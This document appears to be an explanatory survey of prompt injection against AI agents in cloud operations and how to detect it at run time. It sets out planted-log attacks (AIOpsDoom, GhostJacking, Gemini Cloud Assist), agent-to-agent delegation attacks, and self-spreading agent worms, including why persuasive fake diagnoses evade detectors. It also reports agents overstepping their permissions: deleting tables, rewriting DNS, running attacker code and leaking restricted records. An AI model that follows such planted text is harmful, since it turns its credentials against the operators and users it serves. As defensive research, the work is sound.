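# Detecting prompt injection attacks on AI agents in cloud systems at run time

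## AI agents as cloud services, and what monitoring can see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. Companies now run agents as services inside cloud applications, where the agents sort alerts, read logs and support tickets, and change live systems using real credentials. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model follows as if it came from the agent's operator or user. Run-time detection means trying to catch such an attack while the agent is working, using the records that the agent and the services around it produce.

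Prompt injection attacks reach deployed agents as language. Corrupting a model's training data or weights is a separate problem, which two recent surveys of the threats leave out. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for agents on the Kubernetes platform, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring after deployment has had too little attention.

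### The agent loop

An agent's loop starts with a task, such as a user's question or an automatic alert. Ordinary code assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the operator's standing instructions, the task, and whatever the agent has gathered so far. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names an outside function, such as a database query or a shell command, and its arguments. The surrounding code runs the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that nobody knows the loop's length or path in advance.

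Three features of the loop matter for security, according to Podala Narasimha. Tool results go back into the context, so data from any tool can change the next call. The agent picks its tools and their arguments at run time. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so an injection can persist after the task that introduced it ends.

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools that servers offer. The model reads each tool's plain-language description to decide when to use it, so an attacker who controls the description can also plant instructions there. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange tasks and messages.

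### The cloud around the agent

Cloud applications usually consist of microservices, which are small, separately deployed programs that each serve one function and exchange requests over a network. Developers package each program and its libraries as an image. A container is a running copy of that image. It is isolated from other programs on the same machine but shares the operating-system kernel with them.

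Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, starts them, restarts them after failures and assigns each one to a machine. Its smallest deployable unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers that share a network address. A service account is the identity a pod uses for requests to the Kubernetes API, which people and programs use to inspect or change the running system. Access rules define which accounts may perform which operations, and an audit log records each request, who made it and when.

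A small invented shop shows how these parts fit together.

| Part | What it does | Records it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout service | Takes orders from the public and logs its errors, including text that customers typed | Application logs |
| Log store | Collects log lines from every service and returns them on request | Searches and their results |
| Operations agent | Receives alerts, searches the logs and makes repairs | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls |
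| Tool server | Offers the agent MCP tools for searching logs, restarting services and changing how many copies of a service run | Calls with their arguments, operating-system events |
| Kubernetes API | Checks requested changes against the access rules and applies them | Audit log |

Suppose an attacker places an order and uses the delivery-note field to instruct any agent reading the logs to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero copies. The order fails, and the checkout service logs the error along with the note. An alert starts the operations agent, which searches the logs and brings the note into its context. If the model follows the instruction, the agent calls the scaling tool with the argument zero. The tool server forwards the request under its own service account, the Kubernetes API allows it because that account has permission to scale the service, and the shop stops taking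 orders.

Podala Narasimha walks through nearly the same attack, but does not measure how often it would succeed or how well the proposed defences would stop it. The attack is awkward for a security team because it looks ordinary. The attacker used no malware and stole no password, and every program involved did what its developers built it to do.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a financial agent that it is now in debug mode and asks for the last ten credit card numbers it processed. In indirect prompt injection, the user or operator is innocent, and the attacker puts the text into data that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, an email or a log line. The delivery note is an example of indirect injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls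 the underlying fault an authority mismatch, in which a source with no right to direct the agent influences what it does.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written application runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep commands and values apart inside the database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no internal division between instructions and data. The model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training it to prioritise its operator's instructions, or marking retrieved text as data, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule one out.

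David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* explains the name through an incident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to write to that file. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

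Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler could then have written the debugging output using only the capabilities the user had given it. Delegated tokens, which are credentials that name both the user and the agent, apply part of this idea to agents. David C still calls models "inherently confusable", because the confusion arises inside the model, where no permission check runs. The resulting advice is to limit what an agent can do and to assume that some attacks will get through.

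Identity checks alone therefore leave a gap. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which tests a monitoring system for agents on scientific computing clusters, describes the remaining question as whether the observed behaviour of an agent with legitimate access still matches the task it has authority to perform.

### Why a profile of normal behaviour is hard to draw

Run-time security monitors watch software as it runs and raise an alarm or block an action when something looks wrong. Some use rules to flag acts that are almost always bad, such as a web server reading private login keys. Others learn the software's normal behaviour and flag departures from it.

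Containers suit the profile method because operators leave them unchanged after deployment and replace them when their software needs an update (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, 2017). The guidance recommends a list of permitted system calls (a program's requests to the operating-system kernel) for each container, based partly on the type of application inside. *Applying Bag of System Calls for Anomalous Behavior Detection of Applications* (2016) describes a method that learns the profile automatically. It counts how often each system call occurs and ignores the order, which works because a container typically runs a single application. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) reports that one system of this type scored 99.8% on the F-measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

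All of this assumes that a service's code determines its normal behaviour. Steinder and Franke argue that agents break this assumption because the same input to an agent can produce a range of behaviours. An order sent to the checkout service can only select among paths that a programmer wrote, while a sentence in the operations agent's context can lead to any series of tool calls that the agent's permissions allow.

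InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a team's experience with an agent that diagnoses faults. A simple investigation might take 90 seconds and 200 megabytes of memory, while a failure spread over several systems could take 15 minutes and four gigabytes. The article calls it impossible to define normal behaviour for such a workload. Magallon (2026), in *Agentic AI Tooling*, agrees, and adds that the actions most important to detect, such as shell commands, file reads and outbound connections, are routine for an agent. Magallon writes for Sysdig, a security company that sells monitoring for agents, but the criticism also applies to Sysdig's own profile-based products.

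Some baselines for agent behavior are possible. The InfoQ team itself uses one when it halts a simple investigation after eight rounds of reasoning, or at twice the 95th percentile of successful runs if that comes sooner. Agents are also fairly consistent when measured. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models on identical inputs. The most consistent model averaged 2.3 distinct action sequences, and the least consistent averaged 4.2. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each and compared their tool calls. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and their arguments 0.69. With vague requests, the scores fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

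So a monitor can learn which tools an agent usually uses, and in what order, better than it can learn what arguments the agent will give them. For the shop, the arguments matter more, because the same tool call can fix checkout by scaling it to three copies or take it down by scaling it to zero. Real agents are probably less predictable than Yagubyan's figures suggest, since the tools were simulations that always returned the same output and every model repeated the same task, whereas an operations agent gets a new incident each time.

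Without a dependable profile, defenders must use other evidence. Magallon recommends rules for detecting known malicious actions, tight limits on what the agent's container may do (so that any breach triggers an alarm), and a log of every tool call with its arguments. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output and watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

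Each of these records would show a different part of the attack on the shop. The model's input would show the sentence from the delivery note, but not whether it had any effect. The tool-call log would show the request for zero copies without the reason for it. A monitor in the operating system, using a Linux facility such as eBPF, would record the tool server opening a routine encrypted connection. The Kubernetes audit log would show a permitted account making a change it was allowed to make.

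### Measuring a detector

Four measures recur in tests of detectors. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. In terms of counts:

- recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- precision = attacks flagged ÷ all cases flagged
- false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

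Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless work. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at the very low false positive rate that a busy service needs.

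Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set in which 24.5% of cases are attacks. At that rate, about 97% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Now suppose that in the shop, ten of every 10,000 log searches return an injection. The same detector would catch nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

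### Exposure, recognition and action

All these scores depend on what the tester counts as an attack, which varies between published tests. An agent is exposed when injected text enters its context. The model recognizes the injection when it identifies the text as an attack or a risk, for instance in its written reasoning. The agent acts on the injection when it follows the instructions in the text. In the shop, the agent is exposed when the log search returns the delivery note, and it acts when it calls the scaling tool with zero. The model may or may not recognize the injection in between.

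Dong and colleagues tested whether classifiers could detect an agent's exposure to an injection. They marked a step as positive whenever the latest tool result contained an injection, whatever the agent did next, and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity just before it began to write. Across eight models, the classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on kinds of attack, task and instruction absent from their training. The models evidently held information about the injection internally, but this did not reliably protect them. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) highlight a result from the same work for one small model. Among 634 exposed steps that the classifier flagged, the model explicitly recognised the risk in 47.0% and still took an action that was not defensive. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk in its reasoning.

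An agent's failure to act on an injection also does not prove that the agent recognized it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes "incidental bypass", in which an agent ignores an injection only because the instruction does not fit its current task. An operations agent working on a database error might ignore the note about scaling checkout, then follow it a day later while investigating a capacity shortage.

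Detectors differ in which of these events they detect well. Gupta and Tembey ran five methods on 2,000 attacks per model, sorted the attacks by whether the model had complied, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. On a Qwen model, PIShield, a classifier trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, scored an AUROC of 0.898 on attacks that failed but only 0.637 on attacks that succeeded. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the original instruction, scored 0.691 on the failed attacks and 0.949 on the successful ones. Their scores over all 2,000 attacks were nearly equal, at 0.793 and 0.794, and don't show that PIShield was much weaker on the attacks that succeeded.

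## How attacker text enters through logs and other service data

According to *LogJack* (2026), cloud applications typically copy the input that caused an error into the log. Developers often log such details because it is hard to investigate a failed login without the username, or a missing page without the requested address. A person would probably skip over a strange sentence in a username field, but an operations agent passes it to a model.

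### One planted string, step by step

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) follows one such sentence through SocialNet, a test application of more than twenty microservices that imitates a social network. The attacker sends a request to follow another user, but replaces that user's name with a false diagnosis and a repair. The diagnosis is that recent errors come from a web server that can't handle the current encryption settings. The repair is to add a software repository and upgrade the server from it. The attacker controls the repository, so the upgrade would install the attacker's code.

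SocialNet finds no user with that name, rejects the request, and writes an error line containing the time, the function that failed, the visitor's network address and the whole "name". The log store keeps the line along with thousands of others. A customer's typing mistake would have left the same kind of record.

Meanwhile the attacker sends enough failing requests to set off an alert, which starts the operations agent. The agent checks network errors, dropped packets and memory use. At its fifth step it asks for the web server's logs, and the planted sentence enters its context. In the test, the agent concluded that an outdated web server was causing the errors and recommended the attacker's repository. It also looked up the server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. A reviewer would see accurate inside information next to the false claim,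 which makes the claim easier to believe.

The attacker needs no cloud permission for any of this. The service has permission to write to the log store and uses it when it records the error. Access rules would stop an outsider from writing to the store directly, but they allow the service to write there, which makes the service itself a confused deputy.

Many fields can carry attacker text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists web addresses, usernames, domain-name queries and the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser. Whoever writes or requests a file in cloud storage chooses the name, so file names can also carry attacker text, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns agents that investigate break-ins. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry (the logs, measurements and request traces that services record about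 themselves) as a channel an attacker can write to.

In log injection, an attack security teams already know, an outsider uses line breaks or control characters to forge log entries or hide real ones. Strict formatting prevents this but does not stop the SocialNet attack, because the attacker's sentence stays inside its proper field and the log line remains correctly formatted.

### How AIOpsDoom automates the attack

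AIOps is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations, and Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsDoom to test it. They assume the attacker doesn't know which agent or model the target uses, or what the target logs. They also assume the target runs an operations agent, offers a public interface, and records at least some data from that interface in its telemetry.

The attacker first scans the public interface to identify the software behind it, then picks a harmful repair that would sound sensible for that software. A crawler browses the application and collects the addresses that accept input. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors, repeats the crawler's requests with the planted text in each field it can safely change. It also requests pages that don't exist. The attacker can't see which of these requests end up in the logs.

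Systems start the agent in different ways. If the agent responds to alerts, the fuzzer's errors will usually trigger one. If it runs on a schedule, the attacker can wait for the next run. Some agents start when a user files a ticket, which suits an attacker best because the attacker chooses both the timing and the description of the problem.

The wording of the planted text matters more than any of this. A conventional prompt injection is an instruction to drop the current task and do something else. Pasquini and colleagues instead write a plausible cause for the errors, followed by a matching repair. They call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to satisfy a goal through shortcuts that don't achieve what the designers wanted. The agent's goal is to find a cause and a repair, and the attacker supplies an easy answer.

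### Test results

Pasquini and colleagues ran their tests on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that deploys microservice applications and measures how well agents handle faults in them. They attacked three applications: SocialNet, AstronomyShop (an online shop) and HotelReservation. They tried two agent designs, ReAct, which writes out its reasoning between tool calls, and Flash, which adds workflow supervision and takes account of past failures. Each ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and could read telemetry and run shell commands. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious software repository, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting.

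This made 36 combinations, and five runs of each gave 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90% of them.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, repository 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The 90% success rate measures how often the agent's final answer proposed the attacker's repair, as judged by a separate model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. For the attacker to gain control, a person or another agent would still have to carry out the repair.

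HotelReservation was the hardest target because outsiders could only get text into its request traces, which store web addresses. Addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, and this garbled the message. Attacks on AstronomyShop sometimes failed because it produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, and the agent never read a planted entry. The fuzzer there produced only about 5.5 planted records per hundred requests, compared with 75 on SocialNet. The attack still worked in 92% of trials, so it can succeed even when few requests plant a record.

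The attack succeeded 82.2% of the time against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant agent. In a separate test, the same agent received no alert, only an instruction to look for anomalies on its own. It proposed the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs.

The researchers planted ten familiar prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, in SocialNet by the same route. None worked, even against ReAct with GPT-4o, which was among the easiest combinations to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. *Poisoning the Watchtower* likewise found that blunt override commands in logs no longer work on current models. Models have evidently learned to resist text that sounds like an attack, but the text that succeeded read like a colleague's note about a web server.

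Existing detectors had the same weakness. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 flagged none of the planted messages. DataSentinel, a research method that trains a model against attackers who adapt, caught 15% of them. None of the three flagged a harmless line, so a lower alarm threshold might have caught more planted messages, but the paper gives only one result for each detector.

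In an earlier preprint of this work, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested only SocialNet and HotelReservation, and reported 89.2% success over 120 trials. Attacks on Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded 76.7% of the time, less often than in the conference version. The conference figure is probably higher because 60 runs on AstronomyShop were added to the original 120, not because the agent became easier to fool. Both sets of figures fit this explanation, and attacks on this combination would have succeeded in 14 of 15 AstronomyShop runs. The preprint also reports no significant difference between the harmful repairs, while the conference version reports that downgrades worked best. The preprint offers a fuller explanation for the detectors' failure: the planted text agrees with the agent's task, and PromptShields and Prompt-Guard2 were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks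 little like log lines.

### AIOpsShield, a sanitiser for telemetry

The same researchers propose a tool, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It does not classify text as malicious or benign, so persuasive wording gives the attacker no advantage.

During setup, before the agent goes into service, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer against the application, with a harmless marker word in place of the attack. The tool then searches all the logs, measurements and traces for that word, because an outsider's text could appear wherever the word does. For loosely formatted log lines, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, and the tool marks the part that held the marker as untrusted. For strictly formatted records, ordinary code can derive the template.

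Real attackers won't use a marker word, so the tool replaces it with five random strings of printable characters and prompts the model to write a single template that matches all five. If the template fails on any of them, the model has to try again.

At run time, AIOpsShield sits between the telemetry and the agent. When a record matches a template, it replaces each untrusted part with a label and a number, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label and number, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. In the invented shop, the delivery note might reach the operations agent as "DeliveryNote#7". The log store keeps the original for human investigators.

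The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

They also checked whether the missing text made the agent worse at its job. Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 fault-handling tasks three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent failed every run of five of the tasks under both conditions, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any harm. The faults were also ones that don't depend on what a customer typed: a misconfigured network port and a missing database user. A crash that occurs only when a customer enters an unusual character would be a harder test, because AIOpsShield would hide the character.

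The design assumes that a defender can list in advance every kind of record the application produces, that the records have enough structure for templates, and that outsiders' text is rarely needed to solve an incident. The first assumption seems the least likely to hold. To protect the shop, the setup would have to put the marker in a delivery note and then make that order fail in the way that logs the note. If the failure happens only when a payment provider is offline, the crawler may never encounter it. A software update that adds an error message would also require a new template.

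The preprint by Pasquini and colleagues stated that AIOpsShield "fully prevents" their attacks and any direct attack through telemetry, assuming a sound setup. The more cautious conference version warns that the generated templates may not be correct for every input, recommends that people check them, and accepts that some applications may produce records with no usable structure. The researchers still expect defenders to have the advantage, since defenders can read the application's code and outsiders usually can't. But the zero success rate was measured by repeating the original attacks, without testing an attacker who knew about the templates and looked for gaps in them.

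The preprint describes one more step that the conference version leaves out. After the agent finishes, AIOpsShield can replace the labels with the original text so that an engineer can read the report. The preprint advises turning this off if another agent will read the report, because it would also restore the attacker's words.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

The security company Tenable found that attacker text could enter through logs in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for people who run systems on Google Cloud. The assistant can explain and summarise log entries. Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, outlines the flaw, and Tenable's *The Trifecta* gives the details.

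The researchers set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs whenever a request arrives. They sent it a request with instructions in the User-Agent header, and Google's logging service stored the header. Unlike the SocialNet text, this message tried to break out of its field by starting with closing brackets, so that the model would not read the rest as part of the log entry.

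The victim could trigger the attack through normal use of the assistant, either by clicking the "Explain this log entry" button or by asking about the latest function execution. In the second case, the assistant fetched the logs itself. Its answer included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page. The interface hid the injected text unless the victim opened a panel with details about the prompt.

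The attacker got a convincing link into a tool the victim trusted. In Tenable's video demonstration, the victim then enters their credentials on the phishing page. The researchers also described a worse attack, in which the assistant would look up the victim's cloud resources or permission mistakes and put the results into a link. They said this should be possible, given the assistant's access, but they didn't demonstrate it.

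Tenable's list of possible entry points includes ten Google Cloud services, among them load balancers, storage and virtual machines. An attacker has to be able to reach a service over the network but doesn't necessarily need permission to use it. They could therefore send the same text to many public services and wait for someone to ask the assistant about the logs.

Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in early March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries no longer display clickable links. This blocks the phishing attack that Tenable demonstrated, but the model still reads the same log text, so an assistant with permission to change systems would need more protection.

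### Blocked requests and failed logins

A request can deliver an attack even if a security product blocks it. In August 2026 the startup Tenet demonstrated this against agents connected to Cloudflare, a company that filters and routes web traffic. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that when Cloudflare's firewall blocks a suspicious request, it records the request's User-Agent header. Tenet disguised its instructions in that header as a security scanner's findings. When a user asked a coding agent to review the errors, the agent tried to fix the supposed problem by changing the domain's DNS records, which determine where web traffic and email go. The changes allowed traffic to go to the attacker's domain.

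Tenet reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than both models in the AIOpsDoom tests. It also found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable setup. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the firewall had already blocked every request in the demonstration. Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the attack follows the same path as the two earlier cases.

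Straiker, another company that sells security for AI agents, claims in *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) that a single login request led to a ransomware attack on a demonstration coffee shop running on Kubernetes. The username field contained a fake health alert, with invented measurements and a Kubernetes configuration that would supposedly repair the fault. The login failed, and the application logged it. The shop's operations agent read the log entry and applied the configuration, which started a container with broad access to the machine it ran on. The attacker then used the container to encrypt the shop's files and replace its home page with a ransom demand.

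Straiker built the shop, the agent and the attack, and gives no success rate. According to Arrucha, the agent's standing prompt described a login error next to a health alert and told the agent to apply the repair, which is exactly what the attacker had planted. The agent could also create any kind of container, and no policy blocked dangerous ones. The demonstration shows how much damage such an agent could do once it accepts a planted repair, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would accept one if its prompt suited the attacker less well.

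### Tickets, documents and tools

Logs are one of several ways outsiders' text can reach an agent that has permissions to act on a system. Support tickets are a more direct way, because the agent's job is to carry out the request in the ticket. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* describes a security vendor's test in which an agent deleted a table from a live database while closing a ticket in the project tracker Linear.

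Agents also retrieve documents and project pages while they work. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can lead coding agents to sensitive data. The agent uses the developer's permissions, so the attacker may reach material that their own account cannot open.

Instructions planted in a tool's description never pass through the logs. Pasquini and colleagues list malicious tools among the attacks that AIOpsShield can't stop, because its templates cover only the application's telemetry.

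Tool responses can carry an attack even when the tool is legitimate. Tenet's other targets were Datadog, a monitoring service, and Sentry, which collects error reports from applications. Both use keys that websites often expose so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. An attacker can use one of these keys to submit a fake error report that includes a fake fix. An agent that requests recent errors through MCP receives the report as a genuine tool result, and in Tenet's tests the agent ran the attacker's code. Callahan, in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, reports that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. A complete fix would be hard because such a service has to accept reports from unknown browsers.

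### What a monitor can see at the point of entry

None of these entries requires the attacker to sign in to the victim's cloud account, so the cloud's identity records contain no failed login or unfamiliar user. Other evidence of the attack depends on the route the text took.

| Case | Where the attacker's text goes | What the entry looks like |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsDoom | Addresses, headers and form fields | A burst of failed web requests |
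| Gemini Cloud Assist | User-Agent header | One ordinary web request |
| Tenet, Cloudflare | User-Agent header | A request that the firewall blocked |
| Tenet, Datadog and Sentry | Error report | A report with a valid public key |
| Straiker | Username field | One failed login to the shop |

The Gemini case leaves the least evidence, only an ordinary request and log line. Straiker's attack leaves a failed login, but to the shop rather than the cloud account, and public websites record thousands of failed logins a day. A blocked request looks like a sign that the firewall worked.

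AIOpsDoom is the noisiest of these attacks. In the main tests, an alert required more than 100 errors within a minute, which a monitor could easily count. But automated scanners also request many missing pages, and an alert about the errors already starts the agent. Attackers who can wait for a scheduled run, or for a person to ask a question, don't need the burst of errors.

The text itself is the most distinctive evidence of an attack. Pasquini and colleagues point out that there is no legitimate reason for a log to contain explicit advice on how to fix an incident, especially in a username field. Such text may sit in the log store for days before an agent reads it, and a monitor that watches only the agent can't detect it until then.

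## How an attack spreads between agents and services

An agent that follows planted text can pass the attack on to other agents and services. Security researchers call each transfer a hop. Suppose the shop's operations agent has accepted the instruction in the delivery note. It might ask a deployment agent with wider permissions to scale checkout to zero, or save the instruction in an incident ticket that another agent reads a week later. It might also call the scaling tool itself.

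| Route | What moves | What the receiver can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A task in plain language, often to an agent with more authority | That an outsider wrote the request |
| Shared storage | Text in a ticket, file or memory | Who first wrote the text, and why an agent saved it |
| Service call | A structured request made with the hijacked agent's credentials | The text that caused the request |

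The first two routes pass on the attacker's words, sometimes paraphrased, so a monitor that reads text could detect them. A service call may contain none of those words, as with the request to scale checkout.

### Delegation

AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT tickets and other internal requests, can call on other agents for help when they can't complete a task alone. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had turned this feature into an attack. AppOmni's researcher set up a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, the researcher filed a ticket instructing any agent that read it to copy a restricted ticket's description into the new ticket, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so alone.

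An administrator then set an agent to work on the ticket. That agent's job was to read and categorise tickets, so the platform found a second agent that could also change records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. This worked because both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the ticket's author. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

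In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed records to an outside address. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. By default, the platform puts agents deployed to the same channel in one team and lets them find each other. AppOmni recommends smaller teams. It also recommends human approval for powerful tools, because the attack works only when tools run without approval.

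An attack can also spread from the agent that receives a task back to the agent that sent it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with a financial assistant that used A2A to request market news from a malicious research assistant. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages before the final answer. The research assistant used those messages to ask harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant revealed its standing instructions, its tools and the user's chat history. In a second demonstration, the messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered.

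A normal chat interface would have shown the user only the news summary, but the financial assistant's activity log recorded the extra exchanges between the original request and the final answer. Unit 42 attributes the attack to the trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A, and had not seen anyone use it in practice.

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* covers Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications in which a supervisor agent can divide work among specialised agents. Posing as an ordinary user of a demonstration application, the researchers told the supervisor to forward a message, word for word, to the solar panel agent, which could file support tickets for faults it was unable to fix. The agent filed a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund, and the ticket in its log used the attacker's exact wording. The researchers had turned off Bedrock's filter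 for prompt attacks. When they turned it on, it stopped every attack they had tried.

AppOmni and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection for agents, and neither gives a success rate for these attacks. Their demonstrations show that an injection can spread through delegation in real products, but not how often it would.

### Shared storage

According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), stored text does harm only after three events occur in order: an agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file, something later loads the file into a model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action. Each event may be permitted on its own. Zha and Wang argue that loading the file is the most dangerous of the three because it changes the program that decides what to do next. Conventional access control, by contrast, focuses mainly on who can write to a file.

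Researchers built a tool that searches an agent framework's source code for stored items that an agent can write and that later return to its context. It found 31 of these in three open-source frameworks, including task lists and memory files. A scheduled task list is especially useful to an attacker because the framework reloads it without further action from the attacker.

Zha and Wang report attacks that crossed three hops between different frameworks, and low-privilege agents that got more powerful ones to act for them. They withhold the frameworks' names and the attack text while developers prepare fixes. They rate how readily models followed the stored text only as "high" or "lower", which is too vague to compare with other experiments.

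The delay makes this route hard to monitor. In the shop, the first agent might save the instruction on Monday and the second might act on it on Friday, in a session that doesn't contain the delivery note. The second agent's records would show a ticket written by a trusted agent.

### Service calls

A hijacked agent can reach any service that accepts its credentials, even if that service doesn't use a language model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. A calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices. Untrusted content led the coding agent Devin to expose a service to outsiders. Instructions in an issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code, led Perplexity's Comet browser to extract data from the user's Gmail.

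In each case the agent acts as a confused deputy, and the text that misled it never reaches the receiving service. Brodt and colleagues note that an agent able to run code can start a conventional attack, after which the attacker no longer needs prompts. A service call can also create a ticket or a file, which puts the attacker's words back into storage for the next agent to read.

### AgentWorm

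A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one from ordinary text for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents exchange messages in shared channels, run commands and load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. The worm gets an agent to add the attack to that file. The agent then runs the attacker's command whenever a session starts, and sends the attack to other agents it encounters.

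The main experiment tested every combination of three delivery methods, three harmful commands and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. The researchers infected the first agent themselves, then let the agents exchange messages for up to eight turns per attempt, with up to three attempts per trial. A trial succeeded only if the victim saved the attack, ran the command after a restart, and included the attack in its reply to a routine message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

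The last condition shows only that the victim sends the attack. To test whether the attack then infects other agents, a second experiment followed 90 chains, 30 for each delivery method, for up to five hops.

| What one agent sends the next | Success in the 2,250 trials | Success per hop in the chains | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
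| A recommendation for a malicious add-on | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| The full text of the attack | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

The rates in the chains are probably higher because the researchers appear to have used only Minimax-M2.5, their default model and the easiest to infect. The differences between delivery methods are more informative. A link or an add-on delivers an exact copy however the agent words its message. Agents that had to reproduce the full text gradually weakened it, so a "Coordinator directive" might become a "Peer suggestion" a few hops later.

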